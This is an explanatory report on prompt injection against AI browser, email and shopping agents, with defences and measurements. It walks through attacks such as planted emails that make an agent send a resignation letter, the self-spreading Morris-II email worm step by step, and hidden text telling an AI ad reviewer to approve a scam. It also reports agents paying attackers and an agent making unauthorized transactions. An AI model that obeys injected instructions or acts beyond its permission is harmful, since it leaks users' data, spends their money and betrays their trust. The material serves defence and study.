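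ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type for the user, including in a mailbox. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI found against this agent. The user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent comes across a planted email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. It sends the letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

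A language model found this attack. OpenAI had trained it to search for injections that work on the Atlas agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacking model proposed an injection, received a simulation of the agent's reasoning and response, and could then revise the injection and try again several times. Outsiders do not see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find such attacks before they do. The example proves that the agent could fail in this way but does not show how often it would.

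OpenAI used the attacks to train a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent recognized the planted email and warned the user. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

OpenAI says the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. In its post, OpenAI does not say whether the resignation example included this step. A user who reads the confirmation would be unlikely to approve a resignation letter by mistake, but might well approve a reply with one wrong detail. OpenAI also advises users to give agents specific tasks rather than telling them to review the mailbox and do whatever is needed. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully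 'solved'".

At a security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on OpenAI's Atlas and four other AI browsers, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, and that the victim did not have to click anything. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs made Manus, a personal agent, run code from an email before Manus warned the user. The flaw has since been fixed.

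### An email that copies itself

An agent that both reads and writes email can pass an attack on to other people. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that a planted email could make a model send copies to a user's contacts. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) developed the idea into a self-spreading email, which they called Morris-II after an early internet worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how it works:

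1. An assistant receives the hostile email and automatically stores it with the rest of the user's mail.
2. When the assistant later writes another message, the software retrieves the hostile email as background material.
3. The model copies the hostile text into the new message and carries out its other instructions, such as adding private data from the mailbox.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the new message, and the process starts again.

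The email keeps spreading only if the search retrieves it, the model copies it accurately enough for it to work again, the copy goes out without anyone removing it, and the recipient's assistant has the same weakness. A person who reads each draft can stop the spread if the copied text is visible.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested a self-copying email in a closed system with 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five messages written by an affected assistant compromised another assistant. They also passed the email along a chain of 20 assistants. Assistants using Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the email and carried out its other instructions almost every time, while with Gemini 1.5 Pro the success rate fell to 64%. Both models date from 2024.

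Whether such an email would spread widely depends on how many new assistants each affected one compromises. A simple estimate is

R = n × s × p

where n is the number of people an affected assistant writes to before someone stops it, s is the share of them who have a vulnerable assistant, and p is the chance that one message compromises such an assistant. The attack grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With p = 0.2 from the Enron test and an assumed n of 20, R equals 4s, so more than a quarter of the recipients would need a vulnerable assistant. Inside a company where everyone uses the same product, s could be close to 1. Across public email, where people use many different products or none, it is probably much lower.

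The experiment showed that a self-spreading email is feasible. Nobody appears to have seen one spreading on public email systems.

### Threat model for an email agent

The main difference between a business's support agent and a personal agent is that a stranger's message can start the support agent, whereas a personal agent usually encounters such a message while doing a task for its user.

| Question | Sender to a support inbox or web form | Sender to a personal agent's user |
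|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | Anyone who knows the address or can open the form | Anyone who can email the user or send an invitation |
| Where does it enter? | The message that starts the agent, or a form entry that an employee later asks the agent to process | The mailbox or calendar that the agent reads during another task |
| What can the assistant reach? | Customer records, orders and any internal files the business has connected | The user's mail, files and calendar, and any accounts where the user is logged in |
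| What can it do? | Email records to the attacker, change bookings or prices, and pay refunds if it has that tool | Send mail in the user's name, forward private messages, delete events, or pass the attack on to contacts |
| Who loses? | The business, and customers whose data leaks | The user and their employer, and contacts who trust an email from the user |

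## What attackers have been observed doing

Researchers, rather than criminals, are behind most of the documented cases in which injected text made a shopping or email assistant do harm. To judge how far criminals have got, it helps to separate four grades of evidence:

- A laboratory test shows that an attack works on a system the researchers built themselves, such as Gibney's email summarizer.
- A demonstration on a live product shows that an attack works on software people use. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe one at an online bank. The attacker sends someone €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the recipient asks the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it delivers a phishing attack.
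- Hostile text in circulation shows that somebody is trying, as with the phishing emails Barracuda reported in October 2026.
- A confirmed loss requires a victim who lost money or data, and evidence that injected text was the cause.

Demonstrations of attacks are plentiful, but confirmed losses are much harder to find. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

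Finding hostile text on a web page does not show that any assistant followed it. For the attack to work, an assistant has to visit the page, its software has to pass the text to the model, the model has to follow the text, and the assistant needs a tool that can carry out the instructions. Suppose 1,000 assistants read a page with instructions to send a payment, 2% of them follow the instructions, and one in ten of those can pay without asking the user. The page's author receives two payments. If none of the assistants can pay, the author receives nothing, but a researcher scanning the web still finds the same page.

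### Unit 42's study of web telemetry

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, examines injected text that turned up in the company's telemetry, the data its systems gather about the web. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks succeeded, so its severity scale rates each text by what the author wanted:

| Severity | What the author wants | Example from a live website |
|---|---|---|
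| Low | To disrupt the assistant without lasting harm | Make it repeat a nonsense word |
| Medium | To slant a judgement that does not directly involve money | Make it write only praise for a spa |
| High | To make money, or get a scam past an AI moderator | Make it send a payment |
| Critical | To destroy data, crash systems or extract secrets | Make it delete a database |

A text can therefore count as critical even if no assistant that reads it can delete a database. The text about the spa counts only as medium, although it could well mislead a customer who asked an assistant for a recommendation.

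Attackers most often aimed to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) or get harmful content past an AI moderator (9.5%). Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording the injected text, but much of it was simple. Plain visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods. Social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, made up 85.2% of the methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

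Several of the texts targeted agents that can pay. A script on an AI service's landing page contained instructions to sign the user up for a paid "pro plan" and start a Google login. Text on a site with 3D models directed agents to a donation page, and a running blog included instructions to buy a $45 pair of shoes. Two other sites had instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal.

Unit 42 does not report that any agent paid, and the motives are uncertain. The PayPal account had the same name as one of the two websites. A thief would probably have avoided such an obvious link, so the text may have been a joke. The text about the pro plan was part of a product description and may have been an aggressive sales pitch aimed at AI agents, but it could still have led an agent to subscribe without the user's permission.

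### The scam advertisement of December 2025

Unit 42's most elaborate case is a web page that advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Clicking the discount brought up a "Buy Now" button that led to a separate shop.

The page also contained hidden text telling an AI advertisement reviewer to approve the advertisement. The text claimed that new instructions had replaced the reviewer's old ones and that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. They hid and worded the same message in different ways, so if a security tool caught some, others might still reach the model. The page's author had labelled the attempts as numbered layers in the code.

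An AI ad reviewer, like an AI spam filter, can do harm without access to any tools. If it wrongly approves a scam advertisement, the advertising system shows it to shoppers, and those who buy the advertised glasses lose their money.

Unit 42 calls this case the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement reviewer in a heading, but writes in the text below that it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed reviewer. The page is evidence that someone attempted the attack, but it is unknown whether an AI reviewer ever read the page.

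### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues measured how common injected text is on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

Khodayari and colleagues searched web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. About one in 124,000 of the pages searched contained an injection, though the researchers call the practice widespread.

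Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The table shows the objectives of the injections, and some texts had more than one.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for instance with random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
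| Override earlier instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this activity is part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Visitors' comments and posts, where a hostile reviewer would place an injection, contained 220 injections on 127 pages. Among the texts aimed at reputation, 1,040 promoted content or products and 502 demanded positive reviews. The study has no category for forced payments.

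About 99% of the injections were meant to replace the model's task entirely, and 43% also used jailbreak language. The first figure is so high partly because the researchers searched for phrases that override earlier instructions. Copying was common, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. More than half were in the headers that a server sends with a page, so an assistant that receives only the page's text would not see them.

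Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow these texts. They took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%).

Models followed the injection most often, in 3.9% of runs, when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, because this removes the code that shows which passages are hidden. The small models reached 8% in that format. The two closed commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. Some of the low rates are misleading, since at least a fifth of the runs with the full page code ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

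The models had no tools, so the test does not show how often an agent would pay or send data. The test also used texts now on the web, and attackers seem not to have tuned most of these against a particular assistant. A determined attacker would probably do better, as participants in Microsoft's email contest did after many attempts.

### Other sightings and a reported loss

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes another search of Common Crawl, in which Gemini sorted the matches before people checked them. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine optimization or attempts to keep AI agents away. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

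The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten injected texts from live websites. One gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Such precise instructions show only what their author wanted, though a Forcepoint researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* took the precision as the sign of a "weaponized payload". Unit 42 had described a $5,000 PayPal demand a month earlier, and the two companies may have found the same text.

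A fraudulent website that the security company Zscaler discovered comes closer to evidence of a loss. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the site offered a fake programming library and asked human visitors to pay for a key. Hidden text told AI agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool in a closed environment, and four of them paid.

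The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Even a matching payment could have come from a person rather than an agent, because the site was also trying to cheat people.

The evidence in this case is a hostile website and a laboratory test, neither of which confirms a loss, but some accounts go further. Zscaler describes its own test results as "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses.

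One reported case involved a large loss, though not through a shopping assistant or email software. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, a user of the social network X sent the chatbot Grok's wallet a digital token that unlocked transfers through Bankrbot, a bot with access to cryptocurrency wallets. The user then got Grok to decode a message containing a transfer order and forward it to Bankrbot, which moved tokens worth about $200,000. The article, from May 2026, relies on another outlet's report, so it is weaker evidence than an investigation by either company would be.

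### What the measurements miss

Security companies see what their own products detect, and they profit when customers are alarmed. In its study, Unit 42 names four Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the threat before it explains the attacks. This is a reason to be careful with claims about how dangerous the pages it reports are, but not to doubt that they exist, since Unit 42 published their addresses. Google has a different interest, because it wants people to trust Gemini.

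Crawlers cannot read private mailboxes, so searches of the web don't measure how often attackers try injection by email. Common Crawl also lacks most social media and pages behind a login. A hostile site can show the injected text only to AI agents and serve crawlers an ordinary page.

Keyword searches mostly find crude commands. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses implicit, disguised and non-English injections, as well as text in images. In shopping experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Kankaala, persuasive text worked better than crude commands. A planted review that steers a buying agent may contain none of the 3,963 search phrases, so keyword searches may miss the attacks most likely to work.

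Victims may not notice or report an attack. A shopper whose agent bought a slightly worse jacket has no obvious reason to suspect the listing. A business that notices a loss may prefer not to disclose it. To prove the cause, it would need a record of what the model had read, and most of the chatbot plugins Kaya and colleagues studied do not show their owners which passages went into an answer.

### Cheaper fraud or unseen successes

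Few losses have been confirmed, possibly because criminals find older kinds of fraud easier. A fake invoice can deceive an employee whether or not the company uses an AI assistant. Google reasons that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that AI systems used to be hard to attack and often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects this to change as the systems become more capable.

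The scam advertisement and the fake programming library fit this explanation. Both were ordinary frauds against people, with some added text aimed at AI systems. Adding the text takes almost no effort, so it can be worth trying even if it hardly ever works.

But successful attacks may also go unseen, most plausibly in email, which outsiders cannot inspect, and in recommendations, where the harm is small and spread over many shoppers. This explanation is hard to test, because a lack of reports is consistent with both thousands of hidden attacks and none.

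For the public web, the evidence favours cheaper fraud, because few of the texts sought money or data and models rarely obeyed them. For mailboxes and product reviews, it is too thin to decide. Several observations would help:

- Companies that run assistants could search their logs for known hostile texts and check what the assistant did after reading them. If assistants read such texts often and almost never obeyed, hidden successes would be unlikely.
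- Banks and shops could take a random sample of disputed purchases by agents and trace what each agent had read. If planted text turned up repeatedly, successful attacks have been going unseen.
- Researchers could send agents with traceable test cards to hostile pages, and connect email agents to decoy mailboxes that receive real phishing. This would measure how often the attacks now in circulation succeed.
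- Investigators could watch whether criminals start to build scams for machines alone. A criminal who earns money from agents has a reason to refine the injected text and drop the fake comments meant for people.

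## Filters and model training as defences

Developers have four main ways to make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. They can remove hidden text before the model receives it, mark outside text as untrusted, scan outside text with a classifier, or train the model on attacks. None of these limits what the assistant can do if an attack succeeds.

### Removing hidden text

The software takes the full code of an email or web page and passes on only the text that a person would see on screen. This would have stopped Gibney's false invoice amount, which was in invisible text along with the instruction. It would also remove most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, about 87% of which were invisible to human visitors.

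To filter out hidden text reliably, the software has to work out how the page will look. A program that just deletes the formatting code makes matters worse, because it keeps the hidden words but removes the code that showed they were hidden. Deleting every invisible character would also damage some harmless messages, such as those with certain flag emojis.

Hidden text can also be a sign of an attack. Anthropic says the classifiers for its browser agent check for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive parts of a page, and adjust the model's behaviour when they find one.

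Removing hidden text does not stop attacks that use visible text. Hostile reviews are openly displayed, and Forcepoint's forged email thread changed summaries even when it was fully visible.

### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines it with stricter system prompts and a product called Prompt Shields. In one version, the software leaves the words of each email or search result unchanged, but puts special symbols around them and tells the model to ignore any commands between the symbols.

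Spotlighting is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows the developer's warning rather than the attacker's command. In one scenario of LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's email contest, 53% of the teams got past it. It also doesn't protect against false information, such as a forged invoice amount, because the model is supposed to use the data between the symbols.

### Passing on only what the task needs

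Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools often return more data than an agent needs. An agent looking up someone's email address may fetch a whole contact record, including a comments field that could contain an injection. In their method, the software first prompts the model to specify what data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits. A model then extracts the matching data from the result, and the software discards the rest. In this example, the agent would receive only the email address, which leaves little room for instructions.

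This does not work for an email that the user wants summarized, because the agent needs the whole body. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second check, which shows the text to the model and sees whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the software rejects the text or has the model cut out the part that triggered the call.

They tested both steps together on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, with three open-weight models. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. They also calculated

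risk = attack success rate / share of user tasks completed under attack

The result was 0.2–1% for the new method and 3–6% for the best of four older defences. Spotlighting was one of the four, but not the best. However, the test used only three fixed attack texts, none adapted to the new method. The second check would also miss an injection that only falsifies a summary, since that needs no tool call. It might also remove a genuine customer's request from an email, because the request could trigger a tool call too.

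### Classifiers that scan the input

A classifier scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software either blocks any text that scores above it or asks a person to check it. All three detectors in LLMail-Inject were of this kind.

Classifiers miss attacks that differ from their training examples, and they flag harmless text that resembles an attack. The EchoLeak email and Miggo's calendar invitation each got past a classifier. Lowering the threshold for flagging text catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

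Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tried to improve this trade-off with a detector called AEGIS, which uses the model's internal activity. They recorded the average activity for instructions, μ_I, and for ordinary information, μ_K, and calculated the direction

w ∝ Σ_I⁻¹(μ_I − μ_K)

Here Σ_I is the covariance of the instructions, a measure of how they differ from one another. Dividing by it gives more weight to features that instructions have in common and less to their wording. AEGIS measures how far a new text points in this direction at several layers of the model, and raises an alarm only if enough layers agree. If L layers vote, Γ votes trigger an alarm, and each layer wrongly flags at most a share β of harmless texts, the chance of a false alarm is no more than

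exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²)

With 20 layers, β = 10% and half of the votes required, the formula gives about 0.17%. But it assumes that the layers' errors are nearly independent, which is doubtful when the layers belong to one model and process the same text.

Chen and colleagues report that AEGIS raises false alarms on less than 1% of harmless tasks. They tested it on standard language exercises, such as correcting grammar, rather than on a working mailbox, where genuine emails are full of instructions. AEGIS also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a commercial model does not have.

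### Ten attacks in 100,000 emails

Even a very low false-alarm rate can cause trouble, because hostile emails are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 incoming emails contain an injection, and that a filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless emails:

attacks caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

harmless emails flagged = 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only about 9% of the flagged emails are hostile. If an employee checks them, the filter still helps a lot, because the employee reads 110 emails instead of 100,000. If the filter deletes them automatically, the business loses about ten genuine messages for every attack the filter stops, and some of those messages may be orders.

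Better detection would hardly change this. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch another 0.4 attacks on average, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would prevent 90 genuine emails from being flagged. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because a filter that never flagged anything would still classify 99.99% of the emails correctly.

### A detector for email agents

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, published in September, treat an attack as a series of steps. They used all 461,640 emails from LLMail-Inject, 370,724 from the first phase and 90,916 from the second. For each one, they recorded whether:

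1. the search retrieved the email
2. the email got past the defences
3. the assistant called its sending tool
4. the message went to the attacker's address
5. the message had the content the attacker wanted
6. the whole attack succeeded

Only 0.814% of the emails succeeded completely in the first phase and 0.337% in the second. Because successes are so rare, the researchers mainly report a score called F1:

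F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both.

The researchers first trained simple text classifiers to predict the steps. One test split the emails at random, so the training and test emails came from the same mixture. In a harder test, the classifiers learned from the first phase and predicted results in the second, when the defences had changed.

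| What the classifier predicted | F1, random split | F1, first phase to second |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the defences | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| The assistant calls the sending tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| The attack succeeds completely | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| The address is right, given a tool call | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| The content is right, given a tool call | 0.874 | 0.814 |

A filter in real use will face attacks written after its training, so the last column better indicates how it would perform. For complete success, F1 was only 0.024 even when the threshold was chosen using the second-phase results.

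Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the later steps are easier to predict, but the high scores in the last two rows may partly reflect how common those outcomes were. If most tool calls use the right address, a classifier that always predicts the right address will score well. The researchers also report AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the second phase, it was only 0.625 for the address and 0.668 for the content.

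The full detector combines a text classifier, predictions for the separate steps and a set of rules. It also compares the email with the user's request, for instance to check whether the email contains an instruction to send something when the user asked only for a summary. A formula then combines these results into one risk score.

False alarms were a serious problem at first. An early text classifier flagged 65.2% of NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. Adding such texts to its training data reduced this to 0.6%, though it then detected slightly fewer attacks elsewhere.

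With the full detector, catching more attacks still meant flagging more harmless texts. A version meant to select emails for human review caught all 1,272 attacks in a collection from NVIDIA, but flagged 27.73% of the harmless NotInject texts. A stricter version flagged 2.06% of the harmless texts but caught only 2.33% of the NVIDIA attacks.

The strict version had an average F1 of 0.406 over five collections, compared with 0.216 for the best of five published detectors. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, did better on average when the researchers simply asked it to judge each text. It caught 75.16% of the NVIDIA attacks and flagged 1.47% of the NotInject texts. However, a business can run the new detector on its own computers without paying for a model call for every email.

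Hashmi and colleagues also examined a sample of the errors. Among the wrong predictions of complete success, 44% were missed attacks that often looked like ordinary meeting confirmations. Among the false alarms, 30% were technical instructions and 26% were discussions of security or online platforms, both of which would be common in a software company's support inbox. An attacker who knew the detector could lower an email's risk score by adding harmless words, as phishers do against simple spam filters. The researchers have not yet tested the detector in a working email agent.

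### Training the model on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer gives the model examples of attacks and rewards it for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing the user's task. This changes the model itself, so the shop or office that uses it has nothing to install. The method overlaps with training on the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank instructions by their source.

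The developer needs a large supply of attacks. As with its Atlas browser, OpenAI generates many of them with an attacking model called GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

The trained model may still be vulnerable to attacks that its training did not cover. Anthropic says that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, so a model trained mostly against another model may have gaps that people can find. Meta SecAlign had such gaps when tested on the emails from LLMail-Inject. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that attackers who adapted to published defences could get past most of them.

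### Results in developers' system cards

Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test, with indirect attacks from GPT-Red | Average for a single attempt | 0.21% |
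| GPT-6 Astra | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,810 selected attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, as reported by Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, as reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | 2.0% |

The Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Gray Swan test covered agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer, and used attacks meant to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorized payments. Astra did considerably better on both tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own test and 27.0% in Gray Swan's.

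Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a failure rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and 5.5% within 15 attempts for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The same passage lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, but OpenAI's card lists it at 27.0% on a Gray Swan benchmark with the same number of attempts. The two tests must have differed in their attacks or in how they ran the model. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe.

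Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Such results date quickly. Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

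Small models matter more to many shops because their answers cost less. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that, in coding and computer-use tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models at resisting attackers who adapted to it. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Haiku did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly when it operated a computer through the screen.

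The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

Safeguards made a much larger difference to Anthropic's browser agent. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that, with Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. A business that builds its own agent on the same model may not have the same safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 later resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, no failures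 in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

Gray Swan is an outside tester, though it works closely with the developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with British and American government researchers, co-wrote a paper on a large public contest that Gray Swan ran (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Working together gives the developers access to good attacks, but the most widely reported benchmark is therefore not fully independent of the companies it ranks.

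### What 1% per attempt means

Anthropic once reported a 1% success rate for an attacker who adapted to its defences, and PYMNTS described this as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. If every attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. Some targets are much easier than others, and an attack that fails once against a particular assistant will often fail again. Suppose that an attack never works on half of all assistants and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but at least one of 100 attempts would succeed against only 43% of the assistants.

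In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, like the contestants in LLMail-Inject who succeeded after hundreds of tries. But an operator who blocks a sender after five suspicious emails will end the attempts early.

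If an attacker sends an email to 1,000 mailbox assistants and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, two will obey on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If all the assistants run on the same model, the successes may be clustered, with most emails failing on every assistant and a few working on many at once.

### The dispute over a complete cure

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved inside the model. According to SuperAlign, the centre's reason was that current architectures cannot reliably separate data from instructions. OpenAI expressed similar doubts the same month. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

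These claims are compatible, since attack success rates can keep falling without reaching zero. OpenAI makes both. The disagreement is over how much to trust an assistant whose failure rate on a given task is low but unknown, and the answer depends on how much harm a failure would do.

A complete cure is in doubt because of how today's models work, so a different architecture might remove that doubt. For a shop, it means that someone will probably get the chatbot to misbehave sooner or later. That is tolerable if the chatbot knows only the public catalogue, but not if its good behaviour is all that prevents false refunds. The doubt alone is no reason for a shop to give up filters or its chatbot. A filter that stops nine out of ten attacks still saves trouble, and most injected text now in circulation is crude.

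The falling attack success rates imply that replacing an old model is worthwhile, but they do not measure how a particular shop's chatbot will perform, because its plugin may put customer reviews in the system prompt or give the model badly designed tools. They also do not measure how easily a model is persuaded by false information. A model that ignores every injected command may still recommend a kettle because of an invented claim in its listing.

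Better models and filters make it more reasonable for an office to let an assistant summarize routine mail, as long as people check important details in the original. They do less to justify letting an agent send mail or make payments on its own, even if nobody attacks it. OpenAI also tested Astra on deliberately difficult workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Although Astra was told when to ask the user for approval, the rate of unauthorized transactions was 4.3%.

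## Limiting what a manipulated assistant can do

Filters and training make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. Other defences are designed on the assumption that it will eventually follow some, and they limit the damage it can then do. If ordinary code caps automatic refunds at €50, even an email that successfully manipulates the model cannot trigger an automatic refund of €500.

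Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs intended to meet this standard by giving agents narrower jobs, and apply them to ten example applications, including a customer-service chatbot, a product recommender, and an email and calendar assistant.

### Designs for three kinds of assistant

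Their example is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. Their threat model assumes that the chatbot does not read product reviews, so the attacker is either the person typing or someone who has tricked a customer into pasting in a hostile prompt. Kaya and colleagues found that some real shop chatbots do read reviews.

In the "action-selector" design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order, and never sees the result. Whatever a customer types, the worst outcome is that the model picks the wrong action from the list. However, the chatbot cannot help with anything the developers left off the list.

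"Context minimization" allows more flexible answers. When a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the customer's wording, so the instruction is gone by the time the model writes the quote.

For the recommender, the threat is a review that promotes one product or discredits another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a "map-reduce" design, in which a separate model call reads each review and sorts it into fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". The software then adds up the results. A hostile review can still credit its own product with every advantage, as any dishonest review can, but it cannot affect how the system reads the reviews of other products. The shopper loses any detail that fits no category, such as a kettle's irritating whistle.

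Users of an email assistant have no reason to attack it, but outsiders may want it to leak private data, send mail in the user's name, or delete an email before the user sees it. A "plan-then-execute" assistant decides on its actions before it reads anything from outside. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a known address. A malicious calendar invitation cannot add a step to this plan, but it can falsify the schedule that the boss receives.

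The "dual LLM" design, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's output is stored under a label, and the privileged model, without reading the text, can tell the software to put it into an email. The email can still contain something false or private, because an attacker can influence what the quarantined model writes.

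### A reader that cannot send mail

Privilege separation splits an assistant so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot use powerful tools. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested it in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents, using attack emails from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest. They first ran 22,899 different emails against a single agent using GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.83%) made it send an unauthorized email.

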